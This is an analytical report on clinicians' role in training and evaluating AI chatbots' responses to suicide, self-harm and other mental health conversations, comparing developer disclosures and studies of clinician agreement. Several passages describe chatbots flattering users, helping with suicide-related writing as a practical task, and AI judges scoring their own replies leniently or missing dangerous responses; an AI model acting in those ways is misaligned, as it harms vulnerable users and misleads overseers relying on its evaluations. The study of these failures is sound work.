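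Disagreement of this size also affects the headline results. Suppose each response has a correct label and each clinician independently gets 15% of labels wrong. Two such clinicians would agree $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 74.5\%$ of the time, close to the middle of OpenAI's range. If a model's true failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, these clinicians would wrongly reject some good responses and accept some bad ones, so they would measure a fall from 66% to 21%. The failure rate would appear to have dropped by 69% instead of 89%.

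Random error could therefore explain part of the difference between the clinicians' results and the automated ones, but probably not a figure as low as 39%. The calculation also assumes that every response has a correct label. Jafari and colleagues, who found poor agreement among three psychiatrists, question that assumption.

### Testing a model and training it

The clinicians who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o were rating responses that the new GPT-5 had already written, so their ratings tested that model and cannot have helped to train it. OpenAI may have used the ratings to train later models.

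OpenAI doesn't say whether it used the ideal responses in training. It could have trained the model to imitate them, shown them to an automated judge as examples of good answers, or drawn on them when it wrote its guides. Training the model to imitate them would affect ChatGPT's wording most directly, but it would also risk teaching the model answers that other clinicians would rate poorly. In Li and colleagues' study, professionals gave low ratings to real therapists' forum answers. OpenAI doesn't say whether other clinicians checked the ideal responses.

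OpenAI calls the clinicians who graded its model independent, but members of the network could do more than one task, so the same people may have advised on the rules and then graded a model trained to follow them. If so, they may have approved of responses because they matched their own advice. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the graders knew which model had written each response.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on the same day, compares the default model from 15 August with the one from 3 October. This tests the update more directly than the comparison with GPT-4o does, because GPT-4o differs from GPT-5 in many other ways. It still can't isolate the clinicians' contribution, because OpenAI revised its rules, training and product together.

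### OpenAI's updates in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a way to use signs of serious risk from earlier conversations. A separate model records them in short notes, called safety summaries, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time. For example, ChatGPT might answer an ordinary-looking question more carefully if the person asking it was suicidal last week. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), psychiatrists and psychologists from its network, including specialists in suicide prevention and self-harm, advised on when to write a summary, how much earlier context matters and how long ChatGPT should use it.

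This was advice about product design, and OpenAI mentions no clinician ratings of the responses. In its internal tests, safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate conversations. If the 50% means that the share of safe responses rose by half, at most two thirds of the responses in these deliberately hard tests were safe before the update. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy over more than 4,000 evaluations, but OpenAI doesn't say whether people or models gave those scores. The lower score for accuracy matters because a mistaken note about a user's state of mind could affect how ChatGPT treats them in later conversations.

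Clinicians had a larger and clearer role in a public test that OpenAI released on 23 September. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that more than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop it and that earlier tests had focused on emergencies. According to Diario TI's summary of the technical report, *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, the test has 1,215 synthetic conversations, of which 53.5% are not acute, 18.2% are of high severity and 28.3% are emergencies. The simulated users include adults, teenagers aged 13 to 17, carers and clinicians.

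Two specialists independently wrote criteria for each conversation, and a third reviewed them. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points depending on its clinical importance, so one piece of dangerous advice can outweigh several small courtesies. Because the criteria are specific to each conversation, the specialists can reward asking about suicide in one and penalise needless alarm in another. Forty-four adults who had used AI for emotional support also gave their views, but only on non-acute conversations.

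The experts wrote the criteria, and OpenAI used its own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to score the answers against them. Each tested model answered every conversation four times. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that models rate their own replies more leniently than others do, so a different judge might give OpenAI's models lower scores. Diario TI also notes that one company designed the test, chose the judge and published the results. Because the test is open, other researchers can repeat the scoring with another judge, which they can't do with the 2025 results.

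OpenAI found that its models still had trouble asking for the right context and judging urgency. It has not said whether it will train on criteria like these.

In October 2026, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reported newer results from OpenAI, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI's recent models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. The News International's *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning* described tests of ChatGPT's version for teenagers by Common Sense Media, an American charity that focuses on children's use of media. The charity concluded that ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the cases in which its testers thought a referral to crisis support was needed. OpenAI replied that the testing didn't reflect how its safeguards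 work in practice.

Both could be right, because a response can follow OpenAI's policy without including a referral that a tester would have wanted, and the two groups used different conversations. The dispute is again about which reference label to use, which a 99% compliance rate can't resolve.

### Health scores in 2026 system cards

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card or model card describing its abilities and safety tests. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have begun to use HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics, as the core of the health testing in these documents. Clinicians can therefore influence a developer's published results without having worked for that developer.

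But an overall HealthBench score is a poor measure of how well a model responds to suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or grief. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identified 332 mental health conversations in the set. Postpartum depression made up 26.8% of them, suicidal crisis 4.5% and eating disorders 1.5%, or about 89, 15 and 5 conversations. If every conversation counts equally, getting full marks instead of none on all five eating-disorder conversations would raise a model's overall score by only 0.1 percentage points.

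To address this, *HealthBench-Psych* selects 610 conversations that clinicians judged relevant to mental health, evidently using a broader definition. When three language models scored 20 models' answers, the leading models were statistically tied. A developer could use the subset to show that its model is about as good as competitors' models, but not to rank the best ones.

### Anthropic's advisers

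*Protecting the wellbeing of our users* (December 2025) describes how Anthropic rewards Claude during training for appropriate answers about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic determines what is appropriate using human preference data (feedback from "real people" about how Claude should act) and data it generates from its own ideas about Claude's character. In-house experts help decide what Claude should and shouldn't do in sensitive conversations.

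Anthropic doesn't say who the real people are or whether the in-house experts are clinicians, so the preference data could come partly from clinicians or entirely from crowd raters. If it comes from crowd raters, the experts might still correct some of the raters' errors by writing instructions or choosing which data to use, but that is only one possible reading of what Anthropic has published.

Anthropic names two outside organisations in one document. ThroughLine, which maintains a network of helplines in more than 170 countries, supplies the contacts that appear in a banner when a classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts. Anthropic also says it worked with ThroughLine to learn good practice in crisis response. The International Association for Suicide Prevention had begun bringing together clinicians, researchers and people with personal experience of suicidal thoughts to advise on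 Claude's training, product design and testing. In its published protocol for suicide and self-harm, Anthropic adds that it consults "various external partners", without naming any others who advise on Claude's behaviour. Neither document mentions clinicians rating Claude's answers.

Anthropic did publish detailed test results:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
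| Appropriate answers to single messages with clear risk | 98.6% | 98.7% | 97.2% |
| Appropriate behaviour over several turns | 86% | 78% | 56% |
| Recovery after an older model's replies | 91% | 73% | 36% |

For the last row, Anthropic took real conversations about mental health that users had shared through its feedback button, and had a newer model continue them as if it had written the earlier replies. This is a hard test because models tend to stay consistent with replies that appear to be their own. The models score about the same on the single-message test but differ widely on both longer tests. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that one bad reply makes later ones slightly worse, which is another reason to test whether models can recover. But Anthropic doesn't report who or what judged these answers to be appropriate, so clinicians might score them differently.

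Anthropic ran a similar recovery test for sycophancy on a broad range of older conversations. Opus 4.5 changed course in only 10% of them, compared with 37% for Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Anthropic explains that it had trained Haiku to push back more, found that this could feel excessive to users, and reduced the tendency in Opus. A clinician might sometimes want pushback that a user finds excessive, as with the reply that questions the bereaved man's account. Anthropic doesn't say whether clinicians took part in that decision, or how many of the conversations involved users in distress.

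### What Google, Meta, Microsoft and others have disclosed

In March 2026 Partnership on AI, a nonprofit group of companies, universities and civil society organisations, held a two-day workshop on suicide and self-harm at OpenAI's offices in New York. More than 50 people attended, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, mental health professionals, and people with lived experience. To prepare for the workshop, Saltz and Leibowicz compared the public policies of six developers (*AI and Suicide Prevention*, 2026).

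In their comparison, Saltz and Leibowicz found that most developers direct users to crisis services but differ on what else a chatbot should do. ChatGPT may offer calming exercises. When a message seems very likely to concern suicide or self-harm, Google's policy is for Gemini to point the user to crisis resources and not continue the conversation. Meta offers a separate safety model, Llama Guard, that other companies can use to block replies encouraging self-harm. xAI prohibits its chatbot Grok from promoting harm to the user, and DeepSeek had no public policy on the subject. Saltz and Leibowicz suggest that ending a conversation and showing a crisis number may not be adequate support by clinical standards.

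The comparison doesn't describe clinicians rating or writing responses for Google, Meta, xAI or DeepSeek. Those companies may still have used clinicians, since the comparison focuses on policies and products. It doesn't cover Microsoft's Copilot or Character.AI, though Saltz and Leibowicz mention Character.AI's companion chatbots in passing.

A Microsoft Research employee co-wrote Jafari and colleagues' paper. Microsoft AI paid for the doctors' ratings in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, though the paper doesn't describe using the ratings to train Copilot.

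In June, Partnership on AI published a further comparison, *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, based partly on what company representatives said at the workshop. It sorts companies' responses into six common types of intervention and lists problems the companies share, such as how to validate a user's feelings without becoming sycophantic. It also raises the question of how far guidance written for conversations between people can apply to AI.

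Some developers hire clinicians through contractors, which makes the clinicians' work harder to trace. Mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots––Including Claude, ChatGPT, and Gemini* (2026), the press release for the mPACT tests, says the company works directly with leading AI labs but names none of them as clients. Readers need to know which labs pay Mpathic because it also publishes scores for their models. The models did worse on eating disorders than on suicide. Developers may have worked more on responses to suicide, as OpenAI's choice of three areas suggests, or the eating-disorder tests may have been harder.

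### What remains unpublished

| | What clinicians or other experts did | What is known about training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Wrote ideal responses, analysed and rated responses, gave advice | OpenAI trained the model with guides that experts had reviewed; it doesn't say whether it used the ideal responses or ratings |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Advised on safety summaries | Experts helped to update policies and training; OpenAI mentions no ratings |
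| OpenAI, September 2026 | Wrote and reviewed criteria for a public test | Not stated |
| Anthropic, December 2025 | Advised on Claude's behaviour | Advice informed training; Anthropic mentions no clinician ratings |
| Microsoft AI | Rated replies to check an automated judge | Not stated |
| Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek | None described in Partnership on AI's comparison | Not stated |

OpenAI has not released the full guides behind its 2025 results, the clinicians' individual ratings, or details of how it chose the raters. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published crowd raters' and clinicians' ratings of the same responses, so nobody outside the companies can calculate how much the two groups' ratings differ in their data.

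They also don't disclose what share of their training data came from clinicians, which could decide whether the clinicians made any difference. Take the two replies to the bereaved man again, and suppose 70% of crowd raters prefer the agreeing reply but only 10% of clinicians do. If the developer pools all the comparisons and a fraction $s$ comes from clinicians, the share that favours the agreeing reply is

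$$0.7(1-s) + 0.1s = 0.7 - 0.6s$$

If clinicians supply 5% of the comparisons, 67% of all comparisons still favour the agreeing reply, and the preference model is almost the same as before. Clinicians would have to supply more than a third of the comparisons to reverse that majority. A developer can avoid this problem by giving clinicians' ratings extra weight or by using only clinicians' ratings for messages like this one, but none of the developers has said that it does either.

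Developers have reasons to keep some of this private. Saltz and Leibowicz mention legal sensitivity and competition, and a test loses its value if models have trained on the answers. Still, workshop participants broadly agreed that it isn't enough for companies to measure their own systems against their own rubrics. Partnership on AI's *When A Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist* likewise argues that internal checks can't replace independent ones, and objects that companies are solving similar problems separately.

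In August 2026 the nonprofit Transluce published an evaluation of 77 versions of AI models. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between the models and 157 invented users, and used automated judges to score 14 behaviours. More than 30 clinical experts, including some from the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line, helped define and validate the behaviours. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people talk to their chatbots about mental health. Transluce released the transcripts, the judges' results, the rubrics and a template of its agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

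The recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide in these conversations, but they sometimes treated a dangerous situation as a practical task. For example, some helped with creative writing even when details suggested it was about the user's own suicide. Because the users were invented, Transluce could publish everything without exposing anyone, but it couldn't observe what happened to real people afterwards.

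Some families want researchers to have access to users' real conversations. The journalist Laura Reiley's daughter Sophie told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts before she died in February 2025. In a Vanity Fair essay in October 2026, Reiley criticised OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for refusing to give researchers the conversations of users who have died unless those users had consented. Complex's *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* reports that Altman had said OpenAI relies on expert opinion where it can, "but experts also aren't sure what to do". Reiley replied that researchers had clearly said they needed the data. Participants in the March workshop suggested a compromise, in which a trusted third party would hold sensitive conversations and let researchers study them. OpenAI's clinicians disagreed about roughly a quarter of the responses they rated, but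 this doesn't weaken Reiley's case, because researchers would need conversations like Sophie's to find out which clinicians were right.

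## Do clinicians agree with one another?

OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another on 71 to 77% of the responses they rated, which could mean moderate consistency or almost none. Two research teams measured clinicians' agreement in more detail in 2026 and got opposite results. At Stanford University, Jafari and colleagues found that three psychiatrists agreed so poorly that averaging their scores may produce labels none of them believes in. Bentley, Belli and colleagues at Spring Health, an American company that employs mental health clinicians, found in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* that six clinicians agreed well about how safely chatbots had responded to users at risk of suicide.

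### Three psychiatrists who agreed poorly

Jafari and colleagues wrote 90 messages, nine for each of ten ways a response might do harm, such as supporting suicidal thoughts or reinforcing a distorted body image. The nine messages for each type of harm combined three levels of severity with three levels of directness. A man with a drinking problem, for example, might hint that his evenings had changed or say outright that he was drinking far more. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered every message, which produced 360 responses.

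The three psychiatrists had between 4 and 13 years of clinical experience. They practised together for 90 minutes and discussed where their scores differed. Each then scored every response alone, from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors, which is poor by the usual convention. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the highest correlation, for active listening, to 0.556, which is still only fair.

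Agreement was worst on boundaries, meaning how clearly a response explains what an AI system can't do and when the user needs a professional. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, while Psychiatrist A gave 3s, 4s and 5s. In an interview afterwards, C explained that they gave a high score only if the chatbot said outright that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to be offering therapy.

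Jafari and colleagues concluded from the interviews that the psychiatrists had different clinical outlooks. Psychiatrist A put safety first and asked whether each response could hurt someone. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought that a safe but cold response could make someone close the chat and not try again. Psychiatrist C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot usually has no information about. Jafari and colleagues regard the disagreement as principled, not mistaken, because all three outlooks are respectable ways to practise psychiatry.

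Jafari and colleagues also compared topics using the mean deviation, which is the average distance of the three scores from their mean. Scores of 4, 4 and 5 have a mean deviation of 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 have one of 0.67. The mean deviation was 0.598 for responses that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.461 for responses to people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They call this a paradox, because psychiatrists seem to agree least where a mistake would do the most harm.

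### Six clinicians who agreed well

Spring Health's test is called VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health). A language model plays a user who may be suicidal, a chatbot responds, and a second language model judges the conversation with a rubric that clinicians helped write. The company wanted to know whether clinicians using the same rubric would agree with one another.

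Clinicians often disagreed at first. In the first round described in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025), 15 clinicians rated early conversations, with at least three clinicians for each. Two clinicians who rated the same conversation gave different ratings 57% of the time. They matched on 48% of ratings of whether the chatbot had detected risk, but on only 36% of ratings of whether it had then taken appropriate action. Belli and colleagues blamed limited training and answer options that were hard to tell apart. The round was also small. They report 75 rated conversations, but their other figures imply about 75 ratings in total, so at most 25 different conversations.

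The company then revised the rubric and trained its raters more thoroughly. For the 2026 study, language models played ten invented users, whose suicide risk ranged from none to immediate, in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The raters were two psychologists, two counsellors and two family therapists. One psychologist and two of the others rated each conversation. They judged whether the chatbot detected possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, kept up a supportive conversation, and respected the limits of AI.

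The clinicians rated chatbots on each of these five dimensions as "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" or "not relevant". They filled in a form with 30 specific items, and the most serious failing they found on a dimension determined its rating. Bentley and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 for agreement among the clinicians, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.82. All three clinicians gave the same rating in 336 of 450 cases, and they gave three different ratings in only one.

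When two clinicians disagreed, though, they were often far apart. The most common mismatch (63 of 229) was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". This is partly because a single item on the rating form can move a response from one end of the scale to the other. For example, two clinicians might agree that a chatbot gave a helpline number and encouraged the user to ring a friend, but disagree about whether it dealt properly with the user's reluctance to call. Failing to deal with that reluctance can count as high potential for harm. Bentley and colleagues list this as a limitation. It also matters for training, because a developer who hired only one of these clinicians would get opposite labels depending on which one they hired.

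### Why the results differ

| | Stanford | VERA-MH, first round | VERA-MH, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 3 psychiatrists | 15 clinicians | 6 psychologists, counsellors and family therapists |
| What they rated | Single responses | Simulated conversations | Simulated conversations |
| How they rated | Eight factors, from 1 to 5 | Five dimensions, five options | Five dimensions, four options, based on 30 items |
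| Pairs of ratings that matched exactly | 31% to 38% | 43% | 83% |
| Krippendorff's alpha, all ratings together | 0.15 | Not reported | 0.77 |

Much of the difference probably comes from what each rubric required raters to judge. The Stanford rubric gives a 4 on boundaries only to a response that states its role clearly and recommends professional care where needed. A 2 is for a response that has no disclaimer and offers diagnosis or treatment. A response that recommends a doctor, diagnoses nothing and never mentions being an AI fits neither description, so A and C each had to decide which part mattered more.

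VERA-MH has separate questions about human help and about reminding the user that the chatbot is an AI, and the seriousness of each omission is set in advance. Two clinicians with A's and C's opinions could therefore fill in the form identically. Their agreement would show that both can apply the rule, but not that both think it is a good one.

The Stanford results also suggest that psychiatrists agree more about what they can see in the text. Reliability was highest for active listening and for practical, encouraging advice. It was lowest for boundaries, followed by the likelihood of harm, for which the psychiatrists estimated the probability that a user would act on harmful content, in bands such as 21 to 50%. They apparently struggled to distinguish between some of the broad scales. Scores for the severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91. B's scores for empathy and boundaries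 correlated at 0.90, while C's correlated at only 0.05.

Some judgements are easier to make from a whole conversation than from a single response. A chatbot that doesn't ask about suicidal thoughts in one message might ask in the next, but a rater who has read a conversation of up to 20 turns can see whether it ever asked. Not asking was by far the most common serious failing that the VERA-MH clinicians recorded. It accounted for 144 of the 270 ratings on whether the chatbot asked about risk.

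Spring Health's clinicians also had more help in reaching agreement. Besides the initial training, they received general feedback after every 30 conversations. All six were team leads at Spring Health, which wrote the rubric, and they may have learned the same procedures for handling suicide risk there. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated agreement. The company paid for the study, and every author worked there and held equity in it. They hid the chatbots' identities from the raters and published the ratings, but clinicians from outside the company have not yet repeated the study.

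Another reason has nothing to do with the raters. Measures of reliability depend on how much the responses differ in quality. The intraclass correlation that Jafari and colleagues used divides the variance in the scores into three parts:

$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{V_{\text{responses}}}{V_{\text{responses}} + V_{\text{strictness}} + V_{\text{other}}}$$

The first part comes from real differences between responses, the second from some raters being stricter than others throughout, and the third from everything else. Suppose the second and third parts add up to 0.64. If the real differences between responses have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the correlation is $0.16/0.80 = 0.20$. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the correlation is $1/1.64 = 0.61$, although the raters are as consistent as before.

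The Stanford responses seem to have been similar in quality, at least on harm. The three psychiatrists' average scores for severity of harm were 4.32, 3.94 and 4.73, on a scale where 5 means no foreseeable harm. The VERA-MH conversations varied much more, with 31% of ratings at best practice, 34% at suboptimal and 24% at high potential for harm. This difference is a good reason not to treat the Stanford correlations as a fixed property of psychiatrists. But a preference model has to learn from responses that a modern assistant produces, and if most of these are fairly good, expert raters will face the harder task of distinguishing between responses of similar quality.

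The 0.77 may overstate how well the VERA-MH clinicians agreed for another reason, which is that it pools the five dimensions. If every chatbot detected risk well but was slightly repetitive, clinicians would rate every conversation "best practice" for detection and "suboptimal" for supportive conversation. Their pooled alpha would be 1, even though they had not distinguished any conversation from any other. The real ratings were less uniform, but they did differ greatly between dimensions. Clinicians found a serious failure to detect risk in only 4 of 270 ratings. Agreement was weakest on guiding the user to human help, where the three clinicians were not unanimous 34% of the time.

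*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) credits the step-by-step form with making clinicians more consistent with one another and with the automated judge. But the training, the conversations and the rubric had also changed, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed. A fairer test would have the same clinicians rate the same responses with both broad scales and specific items.

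### Checking the Stanford claims

Jafari and colleagues write that disagreement was highest on suicide and self-harm, but in their results the mean deviation was slightly higher for responses that might reinforce hallucinations (0.602) than for those that might support suicidal thoughts (0.598). This alone barely weakens their argument, because psychosis can be dangerous too. The result for eating disorders weakens it more. Eating disorders can be fatal, yet the mean deviation for responses that might reinforce a distorted body image was 0.469, almost as low as for ADHD. Disagreement also didn't rise steadily with the severity of the message. The mean deviation was 0.512 at low severity, 0.497 at moderate and 0.552 at high.

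The gap between suicide and ADHD was 0.137 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.024 to 0.256. Of the ten subjects, ADHD had the least disagreement, and Jafari and colleagues mention no correction for choosing it as the comparison. The 36 responses on each subject answered only nine different messages, so one or two unusual messages could account for much of the gap. If the responses about ADHD were mostly excellent, the psychiatrists would have given them scores near 5 and had little room to disagree.

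Better evidence for the claim is that seven of the ten responses with the most disagreement concerned suicide or self-harm, though these subjects made up only a fifth of the sample. This suggests that psychiatrists may disagree more than usual about suicide, but the study doesn't establish that disagreement generally grows with the stakes. Spring Health's ratings could provide another test because its invented users had different levels of risk, but Bentley and colleagues didn't break down agreement between clinicians by risk level. They did find, though the groups were small, that the automated judge agreed more closely with clinicians when the user's risk was imminent than when it was lower. The Stanford result might lead one to expect the opposite.

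Jafari and colleagues also misinterpret C's scores. They say that higher scores on the two harm factors mean more potential harm, and conclude that C, who gave the highest scores, saw the responses as the most dangerous. But in the rubric in their appendix, higher scores mean less harm. A 1 for severity means that death or irreversible harm is likely, and a 5 means that no harm is foreseeable. If C followed the rubric, C saw the least harm of the three psychiatrists and B saw the most.

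This undermines the description of C as finding the responses both dangerous and inadequate. C seems to have found them mostly harmless but not good enough, particularly on empathy and boundaries. C might have read the scale backwards, in which case some of the disagreement would be a mistake rather than a difference in clinical philosophy. But the reliability of the severity scores was low and positive, and a rater who reversed the scale would tend to push it below zero.

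Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203. Jafari and colleagues interpret this as disagreement worse than chance, with one psychiatrist scoring high when the others scored low. A constant difference in strictness can produce the same result. If one rater gives every response a 4 and another gives every response a 2, alpha is close to −1, even though they never rank two responses differently. Jafari and colleagues also point out that when psychiatrist A gave a 4 on boundaries, psychiatrist C gave a 2 in 96% of cases. But C gave a 2 to 92% of all responses, so C's scores depended little on A's.

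As with the lenient crowd raters, a rater's constant strictness or leniency matters less for training on comparisons. Switching to comparisons amounts to dropping $V_{\text{strictness}}$ from the formula for the intraclass correlation. The psychiatrists' average scores for boundaries were 3.82, 3.54 and 2.13, which makes $V_{\text{strictness}}$ about 0.82. If the variance of each psychiatrist's own scores averages between 0.3 and 0.6, which fits what the paper reports about A and C, dropping $V_{\text{strictness}}$ would raise the correlation from 0.087 to between 0.2 and 0.3.

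That is a large improvement, but the result is still poor. Comparisons also can't remove a disagreement about priorities. Suppose one response is cautious and rather cold, and another is warm but a little careless. A might prefer the first and B the second, however strict either is. We could use the Stanford data to measure how often this happens, because Jafari and colleagues have published the scores. Four models answered each message, which gives six pairs of responses per message, or 540 pairs in all.

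### Would more psychiatrists help?

Jafari and colleagues argue that hiring more raters can't solve the problem. *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that they polled a larger group of more than 100 psychiatrists at the American Psychiatric Association's annual meeting. The psychiatrists split almost evenly in their ratings of safety, empathy and correctness.

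The article gives no figures and doesn't identify the responses the audience saw. An even split would be likely if the presenters chose responses that had already divided their three psychiatrists, so it would be much stronger evidence of disagreement among clinicians if they chose typical ones. Still, the poll makes it harder to dismiss the original result as a quirk of three people.

More raters would make the average score more stable. With a single-rater reliability of 0.269, the figure for all eight factors together, the standard formula for averaging $k$ raters gives

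$$\frac{10 \times 0.269}{1 + 9 \times 0.269} \approx 0.79$$

for ten psychiatrists, which counts as excellent. A second panel of ten similar psychiatrists would produce much the same averages. For boundaries, the same calculation gives only 0.49.

A stable average can still be a poor standard. If half of all psychiatrists would give a response without an AI disclaimer a 4 and the other half would give it a 2, a large panel's ratings will reliably average about 3. In the Stanford rubric, a 3 on boundaries describes a response with a partial disclaimer, but this response had none. This supports the argument that averaging is a policy choice and may produce a policy nobody would have chosen.

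### Error or principle

Bentley and colleagues treat disagreement mainly as something that clearer definitions and better training can reduce. Jafari and colleagues doubt that this would help, for three reasons. First, their psychiatrists had already practised together, and longer discussion might push raters towards a common position, so that the labels would measure conformity instead of independent judgement. Second, the interviews showed that C understood the boundaries scale and applied a deliberate standard. Third, as B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response," and discussion can't reveal a right answer if none exists.

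Spring Health doesn't reply directly, but its clinicians went from matching on 43% of ratings to 83%, which would be hard to achieve if their views were irreconcilable. Belli and colleagues argue that narrow questions reduce variation and let a developer see exactly what went wrong. None of this rules out conformity, and Bentley and colleagues concede that they don't know whether agreement would be as high without intensive training and feedback.

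Agreement among the clinicians (alpha) was 0.81 after the first 30 conversations, 0.78 after 60 and 0.77 after 90. This decline counts against conformity as the whole explanation, because agreement should have risen if feedback had been teaching the clinicians to copy one another. However, each set of 30 involved a different chatbot, so a harder set could have hidden an increase, and any conformity might have developed during the initial training.

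The second detail is that the psychologist was rarely the one who disagreed. In 113 cases, two clinicians gave the same rating and the third gave another. The psychologist was the third in only 7 of these cases, compared with about 38 expected by chance. This suggests that psychologists and counsellors didn't have rival professional outlooks, since the psychologist would then have disagreed alone more often. Instead, individual counsellors and therapists seem to have sometimes applied an item differently from everyone else. That kind of disagreement is closer to error, though the psychologists may have known the company's rubric better.

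The evidence that the disagreement reflects principle is good for boundaries, where C's explanation fits C's scores almost perfectly, but weaker elsewhere. People who explain their scores afterwards may describe a more coherent philosophy than they used. For suicide, the most important subject here, Jafari and colleagues say only that the disagreement "likely" reflects different tolerance for risk. None of the psychiatrists scored the same response twice, either. Rescoring even 50 responses a month later would have helped to distinguish firm standards from guessing, because someone with a firm standard should give much the same scores again.

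For *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists independently sorted 20 posts into four levels of suicide risk using the same written rubric. They agreed closely, with weighted kappas between 0.94 and 0.96, and no two ever differed by more than one level. But 20 posts is a tiny sample, and this form of kappa barely penalises differences of one level. The psychiatrists were also judging how much danger a post signalled, not how a chatbot should answer it. Judging danger may have been easier because it involves fewer questions of value.

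Each side of the dispute is probably right about a different question. When two clinicians disagree about whether a chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts, which is close to a matter of fact, usually one of them has missed something or the item is unclear. Whether every chatbot should say it isn't a professional is a policy question, and a detailed rubric leaves the answer to whoever writes it. VERA-MH marks a chatbot down for failing to remind users that it is an AI, which favours C's view over A's before any clinician starts rating.

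Developers can at least make such choices visible. Jafari and colleagues recommend that developers report agreement separately for each factor and ask clinicians to state their outlook before they start rating. Where experts still disagree, Jafari and colleagues recommend keeping their ratings separate and treating the disagreement as a reason for a person to review the case.

### A language model that applies the clinicians' rules

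A language model can also apply a rubric once the rubric has settled the questions of policy. An early version of VERA-MH's automated judge applied its rubric badly. It gave 88% of its ratings as best practice, compared with 46% for clinicians, and it never rated a chatbot's behaviour as actively damaging, which clinicians did 7% of the time.

For the 2026 study, Bentley and colleagues also had four models judge the same items as the clinicians. Alpha between each judge's ratings and the majority view of the three clinicians ranged from 0.77 to 0.82. These values are not directly comparable with the 0.77 between clinicians, because a majority view is easier to match than one clinician's rating. Each judge was also very consistent when it rated the conversations five times, with alpha between 0.92 and 0.98.

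Overall agreement was a poor guide to how often a judge missed serious potential harm. In 106 cases, a majority of the clinicians found high potential for harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha of the four judges, at 0.82, but missed 24 of these cases, more than any other judge. GPT-5.2 had an alpha of 0.78 and missed 16. A developer who used one of these judges in training would fail to penalise 15% to 23% of the behaviour that clinicians considered most dangerous, depending on the judge.

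The judge's accuracy may also depend on which chatbot it is rating. With GPT-4o as the judge, alpha against the clinicians' majority was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 for those with Gemini 3. The other judges showed a similar pattern, which suggests that the gap wasn't only due to GPT-4o favouring its own style. In practice rounds, the clinicians had also agreed less about chatbots that wrote long responses covering many things. The Stanford psychiatrists' disagreement varied by model too, and they disagreed most about boundaries when they rated GPT-5. Developers therefore can't assume that a judge or panel that was reliable for one model will be reliable for the next.

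Spring Health has since expanded VERA-MH from 10 invented users to 100 and given the judge up to 35 questions, which it answers one at a time. Belli and colleagues used the new version to test models including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Their evidence that the judge matches clinicians comes from the earlier version, and Bentley and colleagues say that new versions need their own validation.

### Clinicians are poor at predicting suicide

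Clinicians could agree perfectly and still be wrong. Psychiatrists have a poor record of predicting whether a patient will die by suicide, the one outcome that researchers can check. According to Jafari and colleagues, a 2016 meta-analysis by Large and colleagues of studies that followed psychiatric patients over time showed that clinical judgement did only marginally better than chance. The meta-analysis also found no improvement over the years.

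One of their psychiatrists said in an interview that the profession's accuracy was 54%, but the paper gives no source for the figure. Accuracy is also a misleading measure for an outcome as rare as suicide. If one patient in 100 dies by suicide, a person who predicts that nobody will is right 99% of the time but identifies none of the patients who die.

VERA-MH's clinicians had an easier task than prediction, because they only had to rate how much risk an invented user was showing. They chose the risk level that the designers had intended in 72% of 208 ratings. In 53 of the 59 mismatches, they rated the risk lower than intended. The language models playing the users may have understated the risk, or the clinicians may have underestimated it. Because the users were invented, there were no later outcomes to show which explanation was right.

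Poor prediction matters most for ratings that include a forecast. Raters using the Stanford rubric estimate how likely a user is to act on a harmful suggestion, which psychiatrists may be unable to judge from a few lines of text. Developers should put little weight on such a rating even if every clinician on the panel agrees. They should be equally cautious about any claim that reducing the responses clinicians dislike will reduce deaths to the same degree.

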